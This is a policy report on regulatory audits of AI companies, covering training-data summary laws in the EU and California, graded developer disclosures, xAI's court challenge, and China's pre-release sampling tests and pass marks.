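# Regulatory audits of AI companies: what they examine about training data, bias and harm, and where they stop

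## What a regulatory audit of an AI company is

A regulatory audit of an AI company is a systematic check, under a law or public rule, of how the company builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI). An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a criterion such as a statute or standard, and reports to someone who can act on the result, for example a regulator, the company's board or the public. The European Union, China, California and New York City have such rules. Some concern the data a company used to train its AI. Others concern bias, meaning different results for groups such as women and men, or the harm a service does to its users.

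Most of these rules developed around particular products and uses of data. The most powerful AI models, often called frontier models, are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer medical questions and sort job applications. The main questions are therefore what these audits establish and whether they govern frontier models.

### Audits and their neighbours

The standard definition of an audit comes from outside AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from ISO, the international federation of standards bodies, describes a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The criteria can be laws, contracts, industry standards or the organisation's own policies. The evidence is anything relevant that someone can verify. It usually comes from samples because an audit has limited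 time and money, so even a competent audit can miss things.

Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits do not guarantee accountability, because others still have to understand and use the information an audit supplies.

A risk assessment is something different: a company's own written account of the harm its service may cause and what it does about it. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, draw the line at the result. An audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, while a risk assessment can end in an open list of risks. (An auditor can of course audit a risk assessment, and EU law on large platforms requires roughly that.)

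Investigations are harder to separate from audits. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees EU institutions, not companies, but it publishes separate procedures for audits and investigations. Under the EDPS (2021) guidelines, an audit normally starts from an annual plan. Staff choose which institutions to audit by risk, using factors such as the kind of data involved and the number of complaints. They usually give at least four weeks' notice, ask for documents, visit the premises, copy records and write a report, then check whether the institution has followed their recommendations. According to the EDPS (2023), an investigation starts from a strong suspicion that someone has broken the rules. The institution receives the alleged facts and the legal case against it, can reply, and gets a formal decision on whether an infringement occurred. Corrections it makes after the investigation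 opens do not affect that decision, though they can affect the remedy.

Audits and investigations overlap in practice. The EDPS calls audits an investigative tool, a complaint can trigger an audit, and an investigation can include an on-site inspection. They differ much more in how they begin and end than in what officials do in between.

A conformity assessment is a check made before a product may go on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that grades AI systems by risk, it is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, meets the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 3*). The seller often does the check itself. The Portuguese government's page *Certification and Conformity Assessment* describes self-assessment, which ends with a declaration of conformity, as the general route for high-risk systems outside products already covered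 by sector-specific EU law. For other systems, an outside "notified body" may do the assessment.

Writers generally count conformity assessment as auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), on the EU's audit rules, lists it as one of five audit types, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat it as a mix of internal and third-party audits. Calling it an audit seems right when a notified body does the check, but generous when a company examines its own paperwork and declares itself compliant.

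A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it can write working attack code for a known software flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading developers, uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems and the organisations that run them. It uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit can include both. A 60% success rate on the attack-code test is an evaluation result, and it becomes an audit finding only when an auditor compares it with a limit set by a standard or promised by the company.

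*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that ISO standards use "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, but it uses "audit" for products because most of the scientific literature does.

### Who does the auditing

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or has someone do it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines it, and ISO counts both certification companies and government regulators as independent bodies.

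Researchers who study AI use the same terms for audits differently, and they disagree mostly about how to classify auditors whom the company pays. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, calls an audit second-party if a contractor performs it and third-party only if the auditor has no contractual tie to the company. Cen and Alur call a hired independent auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. An accounting firm that a social media platform pays for its yearly audit is therefore third-party, second-party or external, depending on the source. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude from this confusion that the actual arrangements deserve more attention than the labels.

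"Third-party" is more useful here in its broad sense, meaning independent of the organisation examined, even if that organisation pays. New York's hiring law and the EU's platform law both let the company pay its auditor, as companies have long done in financial auditing. Lam and colleagues accept this provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards they mention include banning auditors from selling the same client other services and making them legally liable for false assurance.

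When a company pays for its own audit, the auditors tend to get more access but lose some independence. pymetrics, which screens job candidates, funded an outside audit of its tool, and several pymetrics employees co-wrote the resulting paper. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that many researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed this as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". The auditors did get to read the company's code and test it on deliberately biased data, which outsiders could not have done. HireVue, another screening firm, drew criticism for misrepresenting its audit's results and for putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The news organisation ProPublica had no contract with Northpointe, which sells a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but it still showed that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders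 more often than white ones.

The survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* also gives a good picture of how auditors worked before most of today's laws applied. The paper identified 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and collected 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and the detailed questions received about 45 answers.

More than three quarters of the auditors surveyed said they assess the quality of training data, and as many said they assess accuracy and fairness statistically. Only about half look at whether people can report harm or appeal a decision, and 7% used a standardised framework. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results; several cited client confidentiality. Eighty percent had recommended changes that the company never made.

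No first-party auditor reported lacking access to data or technical details, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. The groups had only 11 to 16 members each, so the gap between first-party auditors and the others probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between 58% and 50% is too small to be informative. The sample is also heavily American (90 of 152) and may not represent auditors in general.

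Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but they split 47% to 53% over whether it should define what an audit contains. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that a vague requirement would attract many disingenuous firms offering to meet it. Cathy O'Neil, who ran another audit firm, ORCAA, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow.

### From training data to product

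The audited company can be a developer, a deployer or a platform. A developer trains an AI model. A deployer uses an AI system on people, as an employer does when screening job applicants. A platform hosts what its users post and decides what each of them sees. One company can be all three. Google, for example, trains models, uses them in its own business and runs YouTube.

The way a model becomes a product explains why these audits cover such different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process in stages. The developer first collects text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and harmful material. The developer then pre-trains the model, which is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During pre-training, the developer feeds the data through the network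 and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

Training produces a model. To turn it into a product, a company still has to add components such as an interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system built around several models. Other companies can also build on the same model, for example to make a customer-service chatbot.

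Suppose a small vendor builds a CV-screening tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to an employer. An auditor who examines the employer can count how many men and women passed the screening. If the numbers are skewed, the cause might be the model, the vendor's instructions to it or the employer's cut-off score, and the auditor cannot tell which from the count alone. The auditor also cannot tell from the count whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, because CV screening does not involve that task. The developer may also replace the model next month, which could make the count out of date. However, an audit of the developer would not show what cut-off the employer uses.

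Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. They also want checks on particular uses. Another difficulty is that developers use some systems internally and never turn them into products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how companies build, safeguard and test their most advanced models is especially limited for those used internally.

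### Five questions to ask of any audit

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, healthcare, environmental protection and other fields, and broke each into five design features: its scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges, the professional standards, and what must happen after the audit. One can ask five similar questions about any audit of an AI company.

- What does it examine? The US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition products regularly but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. It therefore overlooked that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.
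- Who examines it, and who chose and paid them?
- With what access? This can run from reading what the company publishes, through sending a model inputs and seeing its outputs (black-box access), to inspecting data and internal records. Every non-AI audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gave the auditor some way to see confidential information.
- Against what criterion? Some laws set a standard to meet. Others only require a company to calculate a number or fill in a form.
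- With what consequence? A finding can lead to a fine, a public report or nothing.

The table compares the main regimes on these questions. The maximum fines for data protection, New York and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, come from Cen and Alur's comparison of audit laws.

| Regime | What it examines | Who examines | Access | Criterion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
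| EU training-data summary (AI Act) | Data behind a general-purpose model | Developer writes it; European Commission supervises | Public sees the summary only | Commission's template | Orders and fines |
| California training-data summary (AB 2013) | Data behind a generative AI system | Developer writes it; no auditor | Public sees the summary only | List of items in the statute | No penalty of its own |
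| China's generative AI rules | Training data and answers of public services | Provider assesses; authorities review | Authorities can demand details of data and algorithms | Lawful data sources; bans on certain content | Correction orders, suspension of service |
| Data protection inspections (GDPR) | Use of personal data, including in training | National data protection authority | Data, records and premises | Data protection law | Orders; fines up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
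| New York City's Local Law 144 | Results of hiring tools by sex and race or ethnicity | Independent auditor, each year | Past applicants' data or test data | Set calculation, no pass mark | Public summary; fines up to $1,500 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | How very large platforms and search engines handle harm | Company assesses; independent auditor checks each year | Company's data and premises | Duties in the Act | Public report; fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

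The regimes differ in how directly they apply to companies that train powerful models. The two summary laws address developers directly, and China's rules cover developers that offer their models to the public. Data protection law applies to developers because training data contains personal information. New York's law is about hiring, and the DSA applies to a developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. None of the six criteria limits what a model may be able to do.

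## Training-data summaries that companies must publish

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to publish a summary of their models' training data. No auditor checks the summary against the data before publication, so it is more like audit evidence than an audit. Its value depends on whether anyone can use it to check something.

### What the two laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that give their models away, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers all stages of training, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question. The summary is meant to help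 people exercise their legal rights. The Commission mainly has copyright holders in mind, but also people whose personal data ended up in the training set, researchers, and companies that build products on the model.

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers who offer generative AI to Californians, free or paid, and it covers models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, but that the statute does not specify how detailed it must be. There is no standard form. Systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

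*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how California legislators made the bill less demanding after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and vague definitions. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and let developers give general ranges for the number of data points.

The table compares the two laws. A token is a word or part of a word, and synthetic data is data that another AI model generated.

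| Information | EU: must disclose | EU: may withhold | California: must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges per medium; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Exact size; share of each source | Approximate size |
| Public datasets | Name and link of each large one | Names of smaller ones | General sources |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licensing deals, and for which media | Names of licensors; terms | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
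| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; a general description of the rest | Names that are not public | General sources |
| Web pages the developer collected | Names and behaviour of its crawlers; dates; types of site; top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains; individual pages | General sources; how and when it collected them |
| User data | Whether users' chats or other services supplied data, and which services | Amount; content | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
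| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if on the market; a description of any others | Amount | Whether the developer used it |
| Copyright | Measures to respect opt-outs | List of works | Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material |
| Cleaning | General measures to remove illegal content | Internal methods | Processing steps |

A public dataset counts as "large" in the EU form if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the developer used.

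The web-page field is probably the most useful one for copyright holders, and it has several holes. A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. If a developer's crawlers took content from a million domains, the developer would have to list the 100,000 that supplied the most. A local newspaper could easily be among the other 900,000. For those, the Commission only recommends that developers answer when a rights holder asks. (Small companies list even fewer: the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.)

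Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that it was unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for each medium or all together. Because video files are so large, a combined ranking might push most text sites off the list.

The form also leaves a gap around Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that many developers use. Because the form treats the archive's snapshots as public datasets, a developer that gets its web pages there has to name the archive if it counts as large, but does not have to list any domains.

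The European Federation of Journalists, which had repeatedly called for more detail, criticised the finished form in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*. The Commission argues that the Act requires only a summary and obliges it to protect trade secrets. For instance, the Commission asks for less detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know what they licensed.

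The deadlines weakened the requirement further. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need no summary until August 2027, and the Commission could not enforce the rule for newer models until August 2026. The policy group Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers might present new versions as updates of old models to get the later deadline.

### What developers have published

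*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a scoring system for the EU summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla.

The researchers split the form into 242 checks. The field for the developer's name and contact details, for example, becomes two checks, one for each. An assessor scores each check as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0, then multiplies the score by a weight for the check's importance. Each check covers one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" score. The researchers average the scores within each section of the form and then across sections, and convert the two totals to letter grades. They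 skip fields that do not apply to a model but count optional ones, so a developer that does only the minimum loses marks. A second person verifies each assessment.

The assessors saw the documents but not the training data, so a well-written but false summary could score highly. Developers can also score highly more easily if the form requires little detail about the kind of data they use. Bria AI, which makes image models, received full marks for transparency in every section on data sources. It used only licensed data, about which the form requires hardly any detail.

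In January 2026 the team searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. It did find five from other models:

- Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative: 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness (A and A+)
- Bria 3.2: 87% and 95% (B+ and A)
- SmolLM3, from the open-source company Hugging Face: 83% and 86% (B+ and B+)
- Bielik, from the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash: 88% and 71% (B+ and C+)
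- Phi-4, from Microsoft: 33% and 25% (D and F)

The Phi-4 result deserves some caution, because the team graded the file for its resemblance to the form, although Microsoft had not labelled it as an AI Act summary. In a field about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, which does not answer the question.

In March 2026, the same three researchers reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers still had not published anything. They argued that if small teams could fill in the form, well-funded companies could too. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future suggested that the companies were delaying because each was waiting for another to go first and none wanted to admit that they all train on essentially the same public material.

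Companies published the summaries around the time that fines became possible. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August 2026. By early December its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, of which the lab had graded 64 and was still assessing 16. The timing suggests that companies responded more to the threat of enforcement than to the legal duty itself, although they also released many new models in those months.

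| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

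The grades vary little within a company. All six graded OpenAI summaries received C+ and D+, and seven of Anthropic's eight received C and D+.

The gap between small open developers and the leading ones is partly due to differences in their training data. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports that it trained Apertus 1.5 on 17 trillion tokens from public text datasets, filtered to respect robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner asks crawlers to avoid. A developer that uses only public datasets can name them all and has no licensing deals or user data to protect. I don't expect OpenAI to disclose as much.

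However, the leading developers also left out information that the form explicitly requires. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the version, so readers could not tell which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners could not know which ones to block. Google published one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that revealed differences between related models. The lab also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, because readers cannot tell whether Microsoft used it.

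The lab judges that another 46 models need a summary and do not have one. Google made 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. The count is preliminary, and some of the omissions may be lawful. For instance, if OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-5.6 Luna, Luna's summary might cover most of what the law requires for both.

Maynard, who also compared the filings, points out that whether a company has filed depends mostly on when it released its models. He adds that every filer ticks the box for publicly available datasets, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

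### What three readers would need to know

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these have three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's goals and the disclosures it requires. The enforcement gap is between what companies must disclose and what anyone ensures they disclose accurately. The impact gap is between accurate disclosure and any change in how companies behave.

To measure the specification gap, Shen and colleagues distinguish levels of disclosure:

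- **1a, dataset information:** a description of the data, such as its size, its sources and whether it contains personal information.
- **1b, supply-chain information:** a description of where the data came from, including consent, licences and the people who labelled it.
- **2a, membership access:** an outsider submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data.
- **2b, subset access:** an outsider sees part of the data, for example a sample.
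- **2c, full access:** an outsider sees all of it.

The EU form and AB 2013 only require companies to describe their training data. Whether a description is enough depends on the reader, and OpenAI's California statement is a good test case. OpenAI says it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. It also says it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets" and that users can opt out.

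A newspaper publisher, for example, needs to know whether OpenAI used its articles, how it obtained them and whether it respected any opt-out, because EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. The phrase "publicly available data" is consistent with any answer to these questions. The publisher needs membership access (2a), which neither law gives it. A complete EU summary would help somewhat, because the publisher could look for its domain in the list.

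The publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about both the chatbot's training and its answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which advises the Court but does not bind it, Szpunar (2026) concluded that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, although he discussed them anyway. The case suggests that a publisher that cannot show its work was in the training data may never get a ruling on whether using it was legal.

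A privacy regulator would want to know what kinds of personal data OpenAI collected, from which sites, how much remained after filtering, and how OpenAI handles people who object. OpenAI's statement confirms that the data probably included some personal information and that OpenAI tried to reduce it. This might justify opening an inquiry but could not settle one, though the regulator can demand the underlying records. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the EU's data protection board confirmed in draft guidelines in July 2026 that data protection law covers web scraping for generative AI. The Commission does not intend the summary to replace developers' obligations to people under that law.

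A bias researcher would need to know who and what the data represents, such as how much of the text about nurses describes women. That requires a large random sample (2b) or the full dataset (2c). OpenAI's statement does not even break the data down by language. The EU form covers languages, but developers can skip demographic details that are not readily available, and they do not have to reveal the mix of sources.

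Even with full access to the training data, the researcher could not tell from it whether the model is biased. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can compensate for skewed data by giving some examples more weight during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. For bias, then, testing the model's behaviour makes more sense than asking for better summaries.

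Google's California statement, which covers products from Gemini to YouTube, is similar to OpenAI's. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic's statement is more detailed than either, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, found in December 2025 that training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially how developers acquire it and what its characteristics are.

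### Why the model does not reveal whether a summary is true

One might hope to check a summary by questioning the model. This mostly does not work.

Training changes a model's weights but does not leave a searchable list of the documents used. A model can learn from a document without repeating it, and even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only some of it. A model's failure to reproduce a novel therefore does not show that the novel was absent from the training data.

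If a model can recite a passage, that is evidence but not proof that the passage was copied into its training data. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models completed passages word for word even though the passages were not in their training data. The models had put them together from fragments.

A subtler method is membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. A tester can compare the probability of a document suspected of being in the training data with those of similar documents that the model cannot have seen. The result may not identify the source, however, because a news article may also appear in quotations, reposts and archives, and the model may have learned it from any of them.

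Omissions are harder to catch than false claims. If a developer lists a dataset, a tester can at least look for signs that the model trained on it. To catch an omission, the tester has to guess what the developer left out. Omissions are presumably also the bigger worry, since a developer has more reason to hide its use of a pirated library than to list data it didn't use.

Regulators cannot learn some things by examining a model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported. For these, they would have to rely on records or on complaints from people who know.

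Access to the data would help a great deal, but inspectors could still have trouble telling whether it includes a particular text. An inspector who searches for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, so someone first has to decide how similar a text must be to count as "included".

Researchers are working on better ways to check what data a model was trained on. An author could put a unique marker in a text before publishing it and later test whether a model has learned the marker, though the developer might filter the markers out. A developer could also make a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, a kind of digital seal, before training and later prove that it trained only on that data. Both methods need preparation before training, so they are of little use for existing models.

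### Enforcement so far

Shen and colleagues compare data summaries with American food labels, which inspired much of the work on data summaries. Food labels are far easier to check because a laboratory can measure a product's vitamin content. But when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of the products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

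California's law has weaker enforcement than food labelling in some ways. It names no agency to supervise compliance, so the state's attorney general would probably have to sue under general unfair-competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, which is hard to show, and they cannot collect penalties. Because enforcement is weak and full disclosure may give evidence to people suing the developer for copyright infringement, a company that cares only about cost would publish something vague.

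The EU has stronger powers. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, order corrections and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether a developer used any specific work, so its review of the summary covers how the form was filled in more than whether the contents are true.

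The office began using these powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it acquired them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that these companies included developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that fails to answer can receive another request and then a fine.

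AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the Commission's requests as a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation. The Commission did not name the companies, and its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. It is therefore unclear how many companies were questioned about a poor training-data summary rather than a missing one.

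Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, wrote on 2 December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had been very cooperative before August and now expects companies to be prepared. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may matter more than the requests for information, because an outsider can learn little from the model. In early December the AI Accountability Lab still described the office as investigating compliance with the summary rule.

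### Too much disclosure, or the wrong kind

xAI, which develops the Grok models, went to federal court to block AB 2013. Its complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap to its methods. It also argues that consumers would gain little from the information.

The trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. US courts accept that a trade secret can be property. Whether a law "takes" it depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep it secret. xAI has a point here, because AB 2013 covers models going back to 2022, when developers had no reason to expect that they would have to publish training-data summaries.

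Sokhansanj thought xAI's trade-secret argument faced a practical obstacle because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their statements without apparent difficulty. If statements that general satisfy the law, xAI would have to explain why its own would reveal anything valuable. But accepting such general statements, while it protects AB 2013 from the trade-secret claim, also makes the law less useful, which is a problem for its supporters.

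xAI's other argument is that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. US courts usually let governments require "purely factual" and uncontroversial statements from businesses. xAI replies that worries about bias partly motivated the law, which would make the subject controversial, and that the usual rule should apply only to advertising or to offers of a sale. Sokhansanj notes that the law does not in fact ask about bias. The advertising argument is the more consequential one, since it would also threaten disclosure rules on finance, health and the environment.

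*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026 and that the company is appealing. In the meantime, xAI has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5 that the Dublin lab rates slightly more useful than OpenAI's. The summary suggests that a company can make some disclosures and stay in business, but it does not refute xAI's legal case, because the EU form lets the company withhold the exact mix of data.

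I think the developers' strongest argument for trade secrecy concerns the mix of training data. Shen and colleagues observe that outsiders know little about which data made DeepSeek's R1 model so good at mathematics and code, and a competitor would pay for that knowledge. Publishers mostly need to know whether a company crawled their work, which is much harder to call a trade secret, especially if Open Future is right that everyone starts from the same public material.

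Even if companies disclosed everything accurately, Shen and colleagues' impact gap would remain. Ordinary users will not read long data inventories, and if every capable model trains on as much of the internet as possible, a user who objects has no capable alternative. Companies can also adapt by over-reporting. After the US required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more of them reported it as an ingredient, since they risked little by doing so. Google's admission that its data may include copyrighted works looks similar, because it protects the company legally but leaves each author unsure whether their work was used. Shen and colleagues propose writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

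Orr, almost the reverse of xAI, thinks that even a complete list of contents would reveal too little, because it would omit why developers chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and outsiders do not know how those crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Developers also make many of these decisions ad hoc and revise them as they go, but the documentation they write afterwards presents a neat sequence, so readers cannot see that other choices were possible.

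This seems right for bias, because the choice of which data to collect and discard affects whom a model serves well. It is less convincing for copyright, because a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her book does not need the company's reasons first, and at present she cannot get an answer.

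## Inspections of training data by regulators

Some authorities can examine more than what a developer publishes, but officials seldom look at the training data itself. China requires companies to test their training data and their models' answers before they open a chatbot to the public, and leaves much of the sampling to the companies. Data protection authorities in Europe and Canada can demand internal records and question staff, usually once the service is running. In the cases below, they relied mostly on documents and interviews.

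### China's test before release

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a technical document of February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, set the standard for this assessment. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

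According to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, the new standard largely replicates the old document and is only "recommended", so it is not binding by itself. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because one of its stated purposes is to support the filing they must complete before release.

1. The company works out what it has to file. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a vendor's guide, describes a full filing for companies that developed, fine-tuned or run a model themselves, and a lighter registration for apps that use a model someone else has already filed.
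2. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a data seller, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It samples again after collection, with the same limit.
3. The company filters all the data with keyword lists, classifiers (models that sort content into categories), human reviewers or a mixture of these.
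4. Assessors sample the training data and check the paperwork on where it came from.
5. Assessors put questions from prepared banks to the model, then count the unacceptable answers and the wrong refusals.
6. The company files its assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. After an important update to the model, it has to assess the model again.

The current standard sets these thresholds for steps 4 and 5:

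| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Personal information in training data | 4,000 items from all the data | Consent or another legal ground in every case |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
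| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

An item is acceptable if it shows none of the 31 risks listed in the standard's appendix. Eight are political or moral, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or promoting pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to answers in fields such as medicine.

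The paperwork checks cover some of the information that publishers want but cannot get from a public summary. Assessors check the licences of at least 10% of the open datasets. They also take at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and look for records of when and where it got them. For another 100 items, they check whether the website had forbidden crawling, and the company fails this test if they find a single violation. Because this sample is small, a company that ignored such bans on 1% of the pages it collected would still pass about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

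Companies do much of the testing themselves and build the question banks and keyword lists. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the standard as a reference. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Scholars disagree about how strictly officials then review the filings. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their assessments with a local CAC office and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan finds that regulators in practice treated registration more like licensing, by withholding acceptance. If Sheehan is right, the published pass marks may matter less than whether an official is satisfied. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center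 for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

### What a sample of 4,000 items can detect

The manual check is quite good at measuring the overall share of bad material. Suppose 3% of a company's text is unacceptable. A random sample of 4,000 items will contain about 120 unacceptable ones on average, and the limit is 160. The standard deviation is √(4,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 11 items, so a count above 160 would be almost four standard deviations from the average. The text passes more than 99.9% of the time. At 3.5% unacceptable it passes about 96% of the time, at 4% about half the time, and at 5% only about 0.2% of the time. (This assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers make no mistakes.)

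However, the same text also has to pass the software check, which allows only 2% unacceptable items. If the software detects every unacceptable item, it flags 3% and the text fails. Assuming the software never flags harmless items, the text passes only if the software misses at least a third of the unacceptable ones.

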